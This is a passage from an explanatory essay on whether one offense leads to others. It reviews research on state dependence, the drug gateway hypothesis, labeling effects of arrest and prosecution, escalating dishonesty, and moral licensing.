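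However, a recent offense can also predict the next one better than an older offense does without having any effect on it. James Heckman illustrates this in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) with people who draw balls from urns, where a red ball stands for an event such as a spell of unemployment. In one version, people have different urns whose contents never change, like the two groups with fixed risks. In another, everyone starts with the same urn, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls, which is true state dependence. In a third, some of the balls in each urn are gradually replaced at random, whatever color the person drew. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, though no draw affects any other.

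A man whose willingness to offend rises and falls with his drinking is like this last urn. His offenses would come in runs, and a researcher who accounted only for lasting differences between people might conclude that each offense led to the next.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose each person starts with three red balls and seven black ones in the urn, and returns each ball drawn along with another of the same color. Each offense now permanently raises the person's risk, and each year without one permanently lowers it. Yet a population with a suitable spread of fixed risks would produce exactly the same records. Researchers could not distinguish the two populations with any amount of data on who offended and when, so they would need an experiment or other outside information.

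### What panel studies find

Panel studies question or track the same people repeatedly. To separate the two processes, researchers can estimate a baseline for each person and test whether that person offends more often than the baseline after an offense. They can also assume that unmeasured proneness follows some distribution across people, such as a bell curve, and estimate its width. Without either step, Heckman notes, people with a high baseline will have more past and future events, and the past events will seem to cause the future ones.

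Giving everyone a separate baseline creates a problem when records are short. A boy with exactly one offense in three years never offends in the year after an offense, so comparing his years with one another tends to make past offending appear to reduce later offending.

In a 1991 paper, Nagin and Paternoster applied the second method to three waves of a survey of American high school students. Earlier delinquency still raised the chance of later delinquency after they allowed for unmeasured differences, which supported state dependence. But among 403 London males in the Cambridge Study, followed from ages 10 to 31, stable unmeasured differences largely accounted for the link between past and future convictions.

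The disagreement may be due partly to the data used. Most offenses don't lead to a conviction, so conviction records are a poor way to detect the effect of one offense on the next. In a survey covering only a few years of adolescence, it is hard to distinguish an effect of offending from a bad phase lasting a year or two.

The estimated effect of past offending on later offending may also depend on the assumed distribution of proneness. A bell curve is a poor description if most people have almost no inclination to offend and a few have a great deal. In *Assessing Stability and Change in Criminal Offending* (1999), Shawn Bushway, Robert Brame and Paternoster used simulations to show that the usual model, which assumes a bell curve, gives biased estimates in such cases. They then analyzed the Philadelphia cohort born in 1958 with three methods, one of which made no assumption about how proneness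 was distributed. With all three, they found that past offending had a pronounced effect on later offending. The bell curve assumption alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, but none of these methods fully accounts for proneness that changes over time.

Later studies have mostly found both processes. In *Temporal Linkages in Violent and Nonviolent Criminal Activity*, Brame, Bushway and colleagues (2005) studied 727 males in Rochester, New York. Lasting differences between the males were related to both violent and nonviolent offending, but their offending also varied over time in ways those differences could not explain. Self-reports and official records gave similar results.

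Mancino, Navarro and Rivers, in *Separating state dependence, experience, and heterogeneity in a model of youth crime*, distinguished two ways past crime might matter among serious juvenile offenders. Recent crime might make further crime more likely (state dependence), or a long history of crime might make a young person better at it (experience). They used psychological tests to measure differences in cognitive, social and emotional skills. The effects of experience were small, and the evidence was stronger for state dependence and for lasting differences between individuals. If this is right, crime is more like a habit, or a situation that is hard to leave, than a skill that improves with practice.

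It is still unclear how much of the link each process explains. Heckman's study of married women's employment is a reason for caution about large estimates of state dependence. Among women beyond childbearing age, past work did affect later work, but methods that poorly accounted for unmeasured differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect.

### The gateway sequence

Researchers have also asked whether using one drug leads to using another. In 1975, the sociologist Denise Kandel published an analysis of two surveys that followed high school students in New York State. She found that students typically started with beer or wine, went on to cigarettes or hard liquor, then to marijuana, and then to other illegal drugs. Over five to six months, 27 percent of the students who smoked and drank started using marijuana, compared with 2 percent of those who had used no legal drug. About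 26 percent of marijuana users started using LSD, amphetamines or heroin, compared with 4 percent of students who had used only legal drugs.

This pattern became known as the gateway hypothesis, which Kandel and Richard Jessor later divided into three claims, according to Oxford University Press' *The Gateway Theory of Drug Use*. The claims are that young people usually start drugs in a particular order, that using a drug at one stage predicts using a drug at the next, and that the earlier drug helps cause the use of the later one. Most of the evidence supports the first claim, although there are exceptions, and Kandel's figures are good evidence for the second. Neither claim establishes that the earlier drug helps cause the later use.

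The main competing explanation is the common liability account, which Michael Vanyukov and colleagues defended in a 2012 paper. On this account, some people are more prone than others to use and become addicted to drugs of every kind, partly for genetic reasons. They use alcohol and marijuana before cocaine because those drugs are easier to get and more widely accepted. The idea resembles Jessor's proposed syndrome of adolescent problem behavior but is specific to drugs.

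Statistical models of drug use can represent both accounts. Scheier et al. (2001) contrast a common factor model with a simplex model, in which young people move from alcohol to cigarettes to marijuana in a fixed order. Suppose each drug in a simplex correlates at 0.6 with the next. Alcohol and marijuana would then correlate at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), because they are two steps apart. But a single factor with a loading of 1 on cigarettes and 0.6 on the other two drugs would produce the same three correlations. This helps explain why Scheier et al. considered the evidence far from conclusive.

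People who take drugs in a different order provide another way to compare the accounts. *Predictors of Marijuana Use in Adolescents Before and After Licit Drug Use* found that 28 participants, or 22 percent of those who had used marijuana, did not follow the gateway sequence. Their order predicted later substance use disorders as accurately as the usual one did. Proneness to deviance and the availability of drugs in the neighborhood promoted marijuana use.

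These results fit common liability well, and they refute the idea that everyone must pass through the same stages. They are weaker evidence against a causal effect, because one kind of misconduct can make another more likely without always coming before it, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some people who get it never smoked.

### A gateway pattern without a gateway

A common liability could explain the order in which people use drugs. In 2002, Andrew Morral, Daniel McCaffrey and Susan Paddock tested whether it could also explain such a large difference in risk between marijuana users and other people, using a simulation based on American household surveys from 1982 to 1994.

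Each simulated young person had a general propensity to use drugs. Some had a high or low propensity, but most were near the middle, according to a brief from RAND (2002), the research organization where the researchers worked. Propensity affected how likely a person was to be offered drugs and to accept them. The simulation took the ages at which people first had a chance to try marijuana and hard drugs from the surveys. Among people with the same propensity, using marijuana had no effect on whether they later tried hard drugs.

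The simulation still reproduced the three main facts behind the gateway hypothesis. Marijuana users were far more likely than others to try hard drugs, few people tried hard drugs before marijuana, and those who used marijuana most often were the most likely to go on to hard drugs.

A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are highly prone to use drugs and 800 are not. All are offered marijuana at 16 and cocaine at 19. The prone teenagers have a 95 percent chance of accepting marijuana and a 30 percent chance of accepting cocaine. For the others, the chances are 20 percent and 0.5 percent. Within each group, whether a teenager accepts marijuana is unrelated to whether they accept cocaine.

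Of 1,000 teenagers, on average 350 will use marijuana, and about 58 of those (17 percent) will later use cocaine. About 6 of the 650 who refuse marijuana (1 percent) will use cocaine. Marijuana users are about 17 times as likely to use cocaine as those who refuse it, and about 90 percent of cocaine users tried marijuana first. But the same number of these teenagers would have used cocaine if nobody had offered them marijuana.

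The link between frequent marijuana use and cocaine use adds little to the case for a gateway effect. If teenagers who are prone to drug use also smoke marijuana more often, nearly all of the heaviest users will be prone, so they will be more likely than lighter users to accept cocaine even if marijuana use doesn't lead to it.

Morral and colleagues' simulation shows that the usual evidence for a marijuana gateway effect would look much the same whether or not the effect exists. They did not conclude that there is no such effect. To find out, researchers need to compare people who differ in their use of one drug but not in their proneness to use others.

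### Twins, laboratory animals and timing

Twins come close to such a comparison. In a 2003 paper, Michael Lynskey and colleagues studied 311 pairs of same-sex Australian twins in which one twin had used cannabis before age 17 and the other had not. If shared genes and family background fully explained the link between early cannabis use and later drug problems, the early user in an identical pair should be no more likely than the other twin to develop such problems.

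The early users had 2.1 to 5.2 times the other twins' odds of later using other drugs, becoming dependent on alcohol, or abusing or becoming dependent on drugs. If 10 percent of the other twins had a given problem, 19 to 37 percent of the early users would have it. The results were similar for identical and fraternal pairs, and remained after the researchers allowed for other known risks, such as early drinking and smoking.

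This is much better evidence for a causal effect than Kandel's percentages, because shared genes and upbringing can't explain it. But something must have led only one twin to use cannabis early. If that twin made friends with older drug users, those friends might have supplied both the cannabis and, later, the cocaine.

Animal experiments avoid this problem because researchers assign the drugs at random. Amir Levine, Denise Kandel and colleagues reported in 2011 that mice responded more strongly to cocaine if they had been given nicotine first, and that giving the drugs in the reverse order did not have this effect. Maria Ellgren and colleagues found in 2007 that rats given THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, during adolescence took more heroin as adults. But Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that earlier exposure to THC did not make cocaine more rewarding to rats. Whether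 one drug increases the appeal of another therefore seems to depend on which two drugs are involved.

These experiments can establish that a chemical gateway is possible, but not how much it matters among teenagers. They also leave out social gateways. A dealer who sells someone marijuana may also offer them cocaine, whatever marijuana does to the brain.

Studies that follow people over time can detect both kinds of gateway. In *Is there a stepping stone effect in drug use?* (2015), the economist Monica Deza modeled young Americans' use of alcohol, marijuana and hard drugs over several years. Her model allows use of each drug in one year to affect use of that drug and the others the next year, and it allows for unmeasured differences that make people prone to use several drugs. She found that using softer drugs had a statistically significant effect on later use of harder ones. The result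 supports a real gateway, but it depends on how well the model captures proneness that changes during adolescence.

Another test uses the ages at which people first try each drug. If lasting proneness explains everything, future cannabis users should have a high chance of trying cocaine even before they first use cannabis. If cannabis is a cause, their chance should rise afterward. Van Ours, in *Is Cannabis a Stepping Stone for Cocaine?*, analyzed starting ages among people in Amsterdam and found some evidence that cannabis leads to cocaine, but unmeasured personal characteristics were the main reason the same people used both drugs.

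Results from Amsterdam may not generalize well to other places. Its coffee shops sell cannabis partly to keep buyers away from hard-drug dealers, so any effect of contact with dealers should be weaker there than in most American cities.

These studies make it hard to argue that a common liability alone explains the overlap in the use of different drugs, but they do not show that the gateway hypothesis explains most of it. A strong common liability combined with a modest causal effect fits the twin, Amsterdam and American findings better than either account alone.

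### From one offense to a different one

There is less evidence on whether theft leads to violence or cheating leads to theft. Panel studies that count all offenses together cannot show this, because past offending might increase only offenses of the same kind. A burglar who learns which houses have alarms becomes better at burglary but no better at fraud. This kind of state dependence would make offenders more specialized over time. Similarly, the studies of inmates in Florida and Denmark found that other prisoners mostly strengthened specialties a person already had.

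To test the causal claim, researchers must find out whether committing a theft this year makes people more likely to commit an assault next year than others who were equally prone to both. Osgood and colleagues came close to this in their study of American high school seniors, and the only significant effect they found of one behavior on another was that of marijuana use on the use of other illegal drugs. This is evidence against large effects between most of the behaviors they studied. It is weaker evidence against short-lived effects, which could fade between surveys, and against effects of theft on violence, because the researchers combined many offenses into one measure of crime.

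Brame and colleagues separated violent from nonviolent offending, but a boy's violence can change over time for reasons other than his stealing. For example, a new group of friends might lead him to become more violent and to steal more.

Drug use does seem to lead to theft in some circumstances. In *Heroin maintenance for chronic heroin-dependent individuals* (2011), Marica Ferri, Marina Davoli and Carlo Perucci reviewed randomized trials in which clinics prescribed heroin to long-term users whom other treatments had not helped. The evidence suggested that prescribing heroin alongside methadone reduced their involvement in crime, likely because they no longer had to pay for street heroin. If so, many of their crimes came from a need for money rather than a weaker general respect for rules.

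Other links between offenses are probably practical too. A stolen car can be used to get away from a robbery, an embezzler has to falsify the accounts, and a drug dealer who can't call the police may use violence to collect a debt. Each link joins particular offenses, and often one leads to the other but not the reverse. These links can explain why some crimes occur together, but not why misconduct clusters across unrelated parts of life.

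A broader effect would require one offense to change how a person feels about breaking rules in general. Laboratory studies of repeated dishonesty address part of this idea, but they mostly test whether one lie leads to another. To show that the effect spreads, an experiment would have to change how often people commit one kind of misconduct, keep their opportunities and companions the same, and then measure a different kind. None of the panel or drug studies comes close to doing this. They give fairly good evidence that offending can cause more offending and that using some drugs leads to using others, but only weak evidence that an ordinary theft makes someone more violent.

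## Labels and the deviant self-concept

One offense could lead to many others if it changed how the offender sees himself. A boy who decides that he is a criminal may feel freer to lie, fight and vandalize as well as steal. According to labeling theory, such a change might come from other people's reactions to an offense rather than from the offense itself.

### From an act to an identity

The historian Frank Tannenbaum argued in 1938 that a child whom adults publicly single out as bad tends to become what they call him. In 1951, the sociologist Edwin Lemert divided this process into two stages. Primary deviance, such as the first few times a teenager shoplifts, is rule breaking that has many ordinary causes and does not change how a person sees himself. Secondary deviance grows out of other people's reactions. If teachers, neighbors and the police all treat the teenager as a thief, he may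 build his life around being one.

Howard Becker wrote in *Outsiders* (1963) that a deviant label can become a "master status", which outweighs everything else people know about someone. Those who learn that a man is a burglar may assume that he is also violent and dishonest. The label thus covers more than the act that earned it, and a man who accepted it would expect every kind of misconduct from himself. But *Decoupling the Labeling Tradition* (2017) reports that researchers who tested Becker's idea in the courts could not separate the effect of the label from that of the behavior behind it.

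### Four routes to more recorded crime

Suppose that police arrest a 15-year-old named Ryan for shoplifting. His arrest could lead to more recorded crime in at least four ways.

| Route | What changes | What we would expect later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-concept | Ryan comes to see himself as a delinquent | Misconduct of many kinds, even if nothing else in his life changes |
| Exclusion | His school expels him, or employers reject him | Crimes that bring in money or fill empty days |
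| New companions | Other parents keep their children away, so he spends time with offenders | The kinds of crime his new friends commit |
| Surveillance | The police watch him more closely | More arrests, but no more offenses |

Exclusion and new companions can also make Ryan's offenses more varied, because idle days and delinquent friends bring many kinds of opportunity. Variety alone is therefore not evidence that his self-concept has changed. A changed self-concept would differ in leading him to do unrelated things that he could always have done, such as cheating on a test or stealing from his sister, even though his friends, school and prospects are the same as before. Even this depends on what he comes to believe about himself, since believing he is a bad person might affect everything he does, while believing he is good at shoplifting might lead only to more shoplifting.

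Deterrence theory predicts the opposite. In *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?*, Motz, Barnes and colleagues (2020) trace the theory to the Enlightenment idea that people weigh the benefits of crime against its drawbacks. After a night in a cell, Ryan should see that the drawbacks are greater than he thought, especially if punishment is swift, certain and severe.

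Deterrence theory and labeling theory could each be right about different people. If an arrest frightened 15 boys in 100 into stopping and led another 15 to carry on when they would have stopped, the average effect would be zero. Studies of arrest and prosecution measure only this net effect.

### How others' opinions enter the self

The sociologist Charles Cooley compared other people to a looking glass because we form our idea of ourselves partly from how we think they see us. Matsueda (1992), in *Reflected Appraisals, Parental Labeling, and Delinquency*, applied this idea to young people in the National Youth Survey, an American panel study. "Reflected appraisals" are a person's beliefs about how others see them. According to an Open Oregon textbook, Matsueda found that parents' appraisals influence whether young people see themselves as delinquent.

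This is the most direct evidence on self-concept, but parents' opinions are partly accurate, and so are people's opinions of themselves. Suppose that 90 percent of the reckless men and 10 percent of the cautious men in the invented town see themselves as troublemakers, because their parents have noticed how they behave. In an average year, 36 percent of the self-described troublemakers would steal, compared with 6 percent of the other men, and the same percentages would commit assault. Self-image would predict both crimes well without causing either.

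Matsueda used a statistical model to estimate the separate effects of earlier behavior, parents' opinions and self-image, but the model could adjust only for what the survey measured. A later reanalysis of his data, *Reconsidering Labels and Primary Deviance*, found that the process explained why delinquents kept offending better than it explained why others started. Lemert's theory predicts this, since secondary deviance requires an earlier offense for people to react to. We would also expect this result if self-image mostly reflected past conduct, because a boy who had never offended would have no offenses for his self-image to reflect.

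Motz and colleagues cite Shadd Maruna's finding that persistent offenders tend to tell a "condemnation script", a life story in which they have no choice but to go on offending. Believing this story could keep someone in crime, but the belief could also result from years of failing to leave it.

### Arrested and unarrested teenagers

Young people whom the police arrest have usually offended more than others. Motz and colleagues illustrate the effect of such selection with a 1990 study by Douglas Smith and Raymond Paternoster. In an ordinary regression, teenagers whose cases went to court later offended more than those whose cases did not. The difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for how officials had chosen which cases to send.

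In *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests*, Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014) used matching to reduce the influence of existing differences between young people who are arrested and those who are not. Of 1,249 young people in Chicago, 58 had their first arrest during the study. The researchers matched 43 of them with 126 others who had similar personalities, families, friends and neighborhoods but no arrest. A first arrest increased both later offending and later arrests. The effect on later arrests was substantially larger, and the increase in offending did not explain most of it.

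The result is good evidence for the surveillance route. If two boys commit the same number of offenses, the one the police already know will collect more arrests, so a study that counts only rearrests will exaggerate how much labels change behavior. The effect on offending itself is less certain, because it rests on 43 arrested teenagers and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. *Under the radar or under arrest* (2019) also found that contact with the justice system predicted further contact among adolescent boys, although some kinds of intervention were associated with less offending afterward.

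Arrest can also close off conventional careers. A National Institute of Justice (2025) summary of research on Chicago birth cohorts reports that people arrested as minors were about 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to graduate from a four-year college. The gap remained among those who had started college. But arrest can affect later crime without limiting education. *Does it Take a School?*, a study that matched arrested and unarrested teenagers in South Korea, found that a first arrest did not harm educational attainment, but violent delinquency was higher among the arrested teenagers for two years. The difference had disappeared by the third year, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting change of identity.

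### Twins with different records

Motz and colleagues compared twins, which removes the influence of shared genes and upbringing. They analyzed 1,903 participants from a study of same-sex British twins born in 1994 and 1995. At 18, the twins reported which of 13 kinds of delinquency they had committed in the past year, including fighting, bullying, lying, shoplifting and truancy. On average, they reported about two kinds.

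The researchers looked at three forms of contact with the justice system, including the anti-social behaviour order (ASBO), a civil order that British courts once used to ban a person from certain acts or places, often after complaints from neighbors. The table shows how many more kinds of delinquency were associated with each form of contact, after adjusting for behavior at age 12 and other differences.

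| Contact | All participants | Identical twins compared with each other | 95% interval for identical twins | Identical pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A night in custody, jail or prison | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.5 | 26 |
| An ASBO | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.3 to 5.6 | 6 |
| A caution or conviction before 17 | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.5 | 29 |

All three estimates support labeling over deterrence. The last is the most trustworthy, because official dates show that the contact came before the delinquency. Some of the nights in custody and the ASBOs may have fallen in the same year as the delinquency, or resulted from it. The large figure for ASBOs also depends on only six pairs. Motz and colleagues call the ASBO an "archetypal label" because it was public and officially not a punishment. But an ASBO could also ban people from public places, so it could change their circumstances as well as label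 them.

As in the cannabis twin study, the main weakness is that the twins may have differed in some other way. The researchers adjusted for delinquency at 12 but not at 14 or 15. If one twin began stealing at 14 and his brother did not, the thefts could explain both his police caution at 15 and his delinquency at 18.

The outcome is unusually relevant to versatility because it counts kinds of misconduct rather than offenses. Twins with a record reported a wider range of misconduct, not just more repetitions of one act. But the researchers could not test whether the added kinds resembled the offense that had brought in the police, and they note that others in the debate over deterrence and labeling had not been able to test this either.

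*Challenging assumptions* (Nedelec and Silver, 2018), an American twin study, found no association between milder contact with the justice system, such as police stops and arrests, and crime measured at least six years later. Together with the South Korean results, this suggests that any effect of milder contact may fade.

### Randomized trials of juvenile courts

Random assignment deals with differences between offenders that matching and twin studies can miss. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) combined 29 trials with 7,304 young people, nearly all in the United States. Three trials used only roughly random assignment, such as choosing every other case. Each trial compared formal processing with diversion, which means releasing young people or sending them to a service such as family counseling instead of court. The table shows effects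 in standard deviations, with positive values meaning more crime after formal processing than after diversion.

| Outcome | Trials | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they reoffended, first follow-up | 27 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.24 |
| Whether they reoffended, longest follow-up | 27 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
| Number of offenses | 7 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Seriousness of offenses | 9 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
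| Self-reported offending | 5 | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.40 |

An effect of 0.15 is small but not trivial. If 40 percent of the diverted group reoffended, about 47 percent of the processed group would. These results are strong evidence that formal processing does not deter the average young offender. Petrosino and colleagues also take the self-reports as a sign that processing changes behavior and not just police attention. With five trials, though, the true effect on self-reported offending could be zero.

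The trials give weaker support to labeling. Processing increased reoffending by 0.16 compared with diversion to a service, but by only 0.04 compared with simple release, and neither figure was statistically significant. Boys whom the police send home avoid the court's label, just as those sent to counseling do, so if the label caused most of the harm, the two comparisons should give similar results. The difference suggests that some of the apparent harm of processing is the benefit of counseling.

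Processing seemed most harmful in samples where most of the young people already had a record (0.29). In the three trials limited to first-time offenders, it was associated with less crime (−0.31), although that result could be due to chance. This pattern is a further difficulty for the labeling account, because a first official label should matter most, since a boy with five court appearances has little reputation left to lose. The trials also usually began after police contact or referral to a diversion program, so even the diverted group had often already been labeled in some way.

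### Strict and lenient prosecutors

*Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) studied 67,060 cases of minor nonviolent crime in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. A prosecutor decides at the first hearing whether to pursue or drop such a case. Some prosecutors drop more cases than others, and defendants are assigned to them by work schedule, so for about 10 percent of defendants, prosecution depends on chance.

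In this group, about 55 percent of the people the county prosecuted faced a new criminal complaint within two years, compared with about 26 percent of those whose cases it dropped. Dropping the case reduced the chance of a new complaint by 81 percent among people with no earlier criminal record, but had no clear effect among those who already had one. The prosecutor's name was missing for two-thirds of cases, but several checks suggested that this had not distorted the results.

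Some of the new offenses were of a different type from the old ones. The study excluded anyone whose original case involved violence, yet dropping the case reduced later charges for violent offenses by 65 percent and for theft and disorder by 83 percent. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that the reaction to one kind of offense can increase another kind.

Surveillance could explain part of the effect, because Massachusetts police can see state criminal records from their patrol cars. Agan and colleagues therefore divided offenses into those where officers can choose whether to make an arrest and those where they have less choice, such as crimes with a victim. Among first-time defendants, the clearest reduction was in the second kind of offense, which suggests a real change in behavior.

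Agan and colleagues think the criminal record itself is the main cause. In Massachusetts, prosecution creates a record of the charge that some employers can see even without a conviction. In field experiments, employers were less likely to call back applicants with a misdemeanor arrest. The effect on new complaints appeared within three months, which is probably too soon for many job applications to have failed. But a defendant may realize at once that he has less to lose, and he can do so without coming to think of himself as a criminal.

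Agan and colleagues cite several studies in which penalties for traffic violations or drunk driving, which do not usually create a criminal record, reduced later violations. Punishment may therefore deter when it leaves a person's prospects intact and backfire when it damages them, though drivers and petty offenders differ in other ways.

The contrast between the Boston defendants and the first-time offenders in the juvenile trials also fits this explanation, because employers can usually learn less about a juvenile case than an adult one. If self-concept were the main route, we might expect the opposite result, because teenagers' identities are less settled than adults'.

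### The share that runs through self-concept

Official reactions sometimes increase offending, and they increase arrests more than they increase offending. None of the stronger studies of justice contact shows that a changed self-concept caused the later crime, so researchers do not know what fraction of the extra offending, if any, comes from a new identity. Matsueda's work makes some effect of self-image plausible, but it does not separate how much a delinquent self-image causes misconduct from how much it accurately reflects past misconduct.

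Spreading from minor nonviolent crime to violence does not prove that a person's self-concept has changed, either. A young man who can't find a steady job, like Carl when he was out of work, may commit more varied crimes without changing his opinion of himself.

A better experiment would give all young offenders the same penalty, confidential record and supervision, but randomly vary whether officials describe each one as a delinquent or as someone who made a mistake. Researchers would then measure the offenders' self-concept and misconduct unrelated to their offenses, such as cheating at school. If those described as delinquents cheated more, and only those whose self-concept had worsened did so, that would be strong evidence that the change in self-concept caused the cheating.

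## What people do after a small transgression

Most small wrongs don't lead to an arrest or an official label, so any effect they have on later conduct has to come from the wrongdoer's own reaction. Suppose Nina claims $10 in expenses for a taxi ride she never took, and nobody notices. Psychologists have made three different predictions about what she will do next.

One prediction is escalation. Nina feels less uneasy about her second false expense claim than her first, and before long she is claiming $50. She may also relax her standards by telling herself that everyone pads a little, a kind of self-justification that psychologists call moral disengagement. Another prediction is compensation. The lie damages Nina's picture of herself as a decent person, so she does something good to repair it, such as giving to charity. The last prediction is consistency. According to self-perception theory,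 people infer what they are like from what they do, so Nina may decide that honest expense claims don't matter much to her and keep claiming $10.

None of these ideas by itself implies that Nina will start shoplifting. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that self-perception theory predicts consistency only when both acts are of a similar kind. Fading unease could make other kinds of wrongdoing easier for Nina, but only if she becomes less uneasy about breaking rules in general, not just about expense claims.

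Moral licensing occurs when doing something good makes a person behave worse afterward than she otherwise would have. Nina's padding her claim would be licensing if she did it because she had given blood that morning, but not if she did it because she had padded the last one. Everyday language makes licensing easy to confuse with escalation. For example, Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, describes the popular belief that breaking a small rule "gives us license" to break a larger one, which is escalation.

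### Lies that grow

The best-known evidence for escalation is a 2016 experiment by Neil Garrett and colleagues. Participants saw photographs of jars holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advised a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much each jar held. In some rounds, overstating the amount earned the participant more money at the partner's expense, while in others accurate advice paid best for both. The researchers could compare advice from the two kinds of round to estimate the size of each lie without telling anyone to lie.

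Among 55 participants, self-serving lies grew over 60 rounds. These lies averaged about £7 when they hurt the partner and £13 when they also helped the partner. In a second experiment with 25 people, lies that benefited only the participant grew, while lies that benefited only the partner did not grow reliably. This makes boredom or tiredness an unlikely explanation, since either should have affected both kinds of lie.

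Garrett and colleagues also scanned the brains of 25 participants, focusing on the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Its response to a self-serving lie of a given size weakened with repetition, and a larger drop tended to come before a larger increase in the next lie. Engelmann and Fehr (2016) note that the payouts varied at random, so the brain was not simply getting used to rewards. But the sample was small, and the amygdala responds to many things besides guilt, so this is only suggestive evidence that fading unease causes lies to grow.

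The behavioral result is stronger because the same people told larger lies as time went on, so lasting differences between people can't explain the trend. However, the researchers did not randomly assign who would tell an early lie. Participants might have become bolder simply because they grew used to a task in which nobody checked their answers.

In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) tested whether people cheat more when temptation grows gradually. In some of their experiments, the reward for cheating rose in small steps for one group and jumped abruptly for another. Both groups had the same incentive to cheat in the final round, but the gradual group cheated more. Its members had also done more to rationalize their behavior just before that round. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, asking people to think about risks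 and bad outcomes just before they had a chance to cheat prevented the cheating.

Welsh and colleagues varied how temptation changed over the rounds, but they did not control whether people had already cheated. A participant who stayed honest in the early rounds still belonged to the gradual group. The experiments therefore show that the path to a large temptation affects cheating, but they are less direct evidence that a first wrong causes the next.

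Other studies point the other way. Jacobs reports four experiments in which people were more likely to act corruptly when the opportunity came suddenly than when they approached it by steps. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* found a slight fall in dishonesty over time in its first experiment, though this result was exploratory. The paper suggests that the payment rule may matter, because its experiment paid for every correct answer while Garrett and colleagues paid for one round chosen at random.

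### When cheating becomes routine

Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, asked whether some people eventually stop deciding each time and just cheat. Participants saw dots flash on a screen for a second and reported which side had more dots. One side always paid 5 cents and the other always paid 0.5 cents, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers looked at the rounds in which choosing the better-paid side was a lie, and counted participants as continuous cheaters if they chose that side in every round of the last tenth.

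More than half of 36 students met this definition in the first experiment, but only 19 percent of 78 did in the second. Continuous cheaters also answered faster after they began. In the first experiment, their average time on rounds where the better-paid answer was false fell from 0.66 to 0.39 seconds, which suggests they had stopped looking closely at the dots.

Some of these cases hardly count as transitions from honesty to cheating. In the second experiment, at least one person cheated continuously from the first paid round. The researchers had told participants which side paid more, but some may have needed a few minutes to feel sure that wrong answers brought no penalty. The pattern fits escalation, but it also fits people with different levels of honesty learning how the game works.

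Cheating was also easy to interrupt. In a third experiment with 79 people, 45 percent of those who saw their running earnings became continuous cheaters, compared with 10 percent of those who saw how often they had chosen each side. Before the final round of the second experiment, participants could switch to a scheme that removed any reason to lie by paying the same for both sides. Five of the 15 continuous cheaters switched, although even an honest player would earn less that way.

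### Whether good deeds license bad ones

The evidence for moral licensing once looked solid. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If behavior follows a bell curve, the typical person who had just done something good behaved worse than about 62 percent of people who had not.

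These studies averaged 81 participants. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.31 less than 30 percent of the time, and an 80 percent chance would require about 330 people. When most studies are this small, those that reach significance by luck are easier to publish. Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two methods to correct for missing studies. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to −0.05, which is effectively zero.

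Ferguson and colleagues recount that most attempts to repeat the best-known experiments have either failed or found a much smaller effect. In 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who were first given a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were later more likely to show bias in an imaginary hiring decision. A large replication across many laboratories found the same effect, but with a size of 0.15 instead of 0.87. Other teams failed to reproduce the findings that writing about one's own good qualities reduces donations to charity, that environmentally friendly behavior leads to cheating, and that recalling a good deed reduces giving.

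The newest meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), offers a reason for the mixed record. It covered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 when other people could see what participants did and −0.01 when nobody could. Rotella and colleagues had preregistered this prediction. They think a good deed earns people a reputation that can withstand a lapse, so moving experiments online, where participants are alone, would make the effect disappear.

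This is plausible, but the evidence compares separate studies rather than people randomly assigned to be watched or left alone within one study. The experiments with an observer may have differed in other ways, such as when they were run or what topic they covered. Even if licensing is real, it has little bearing on clustering, because it concerns what people do after behaving well.

### After a wrong

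To test how a transgression affects later behavior, researchers can randomly assign some people to commit, recall or imagine one, and then give everyone a chance to behave well or badly. In a 1969 experiment, people who thought they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely than others to volunteer for an environmental campaign. Ferguson and colleagues combined 132 results from such experiments, with 14,443 participants.

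| Second act | Results | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as volunteering | 113 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| Bad, such as cheating | 18 | −0.02 | −0.28 to 0.24 |

Positive numbers mean compensation, or better behavior after a wrong, and negative numbers mean consistency. On average, people who had done something wrong did more good afterward but were neither more nor less likely to do something bad. Nina might therefore give to charity and keep padding her claims.

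The evidence for compensation is weaker than the table suggests. Corrections for missing studies lower the average effect from 0.27 to 0.12 or to about zero, although Ferguson and colleagues warn that such corrections can go too far when studies are small and varied. The average effect was also smaller when people acted in the second task (0.16) than when they only said what they would do (0.30). Many of the "wrongs" were mild, and in 43 of the results they were failures to do good, such as turning down a request for help.

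Although the average effect of bad acts is −0.02, the true effect seems to vary a great deal between experiments, so a first wrong may lead to further wrongdoing in some and restraint in others. The interval also allows for a modest average tendency toward more wrongdoing. At −0.28, the typical person who had done wrong would behave worse than about 61 percent of those who had not.

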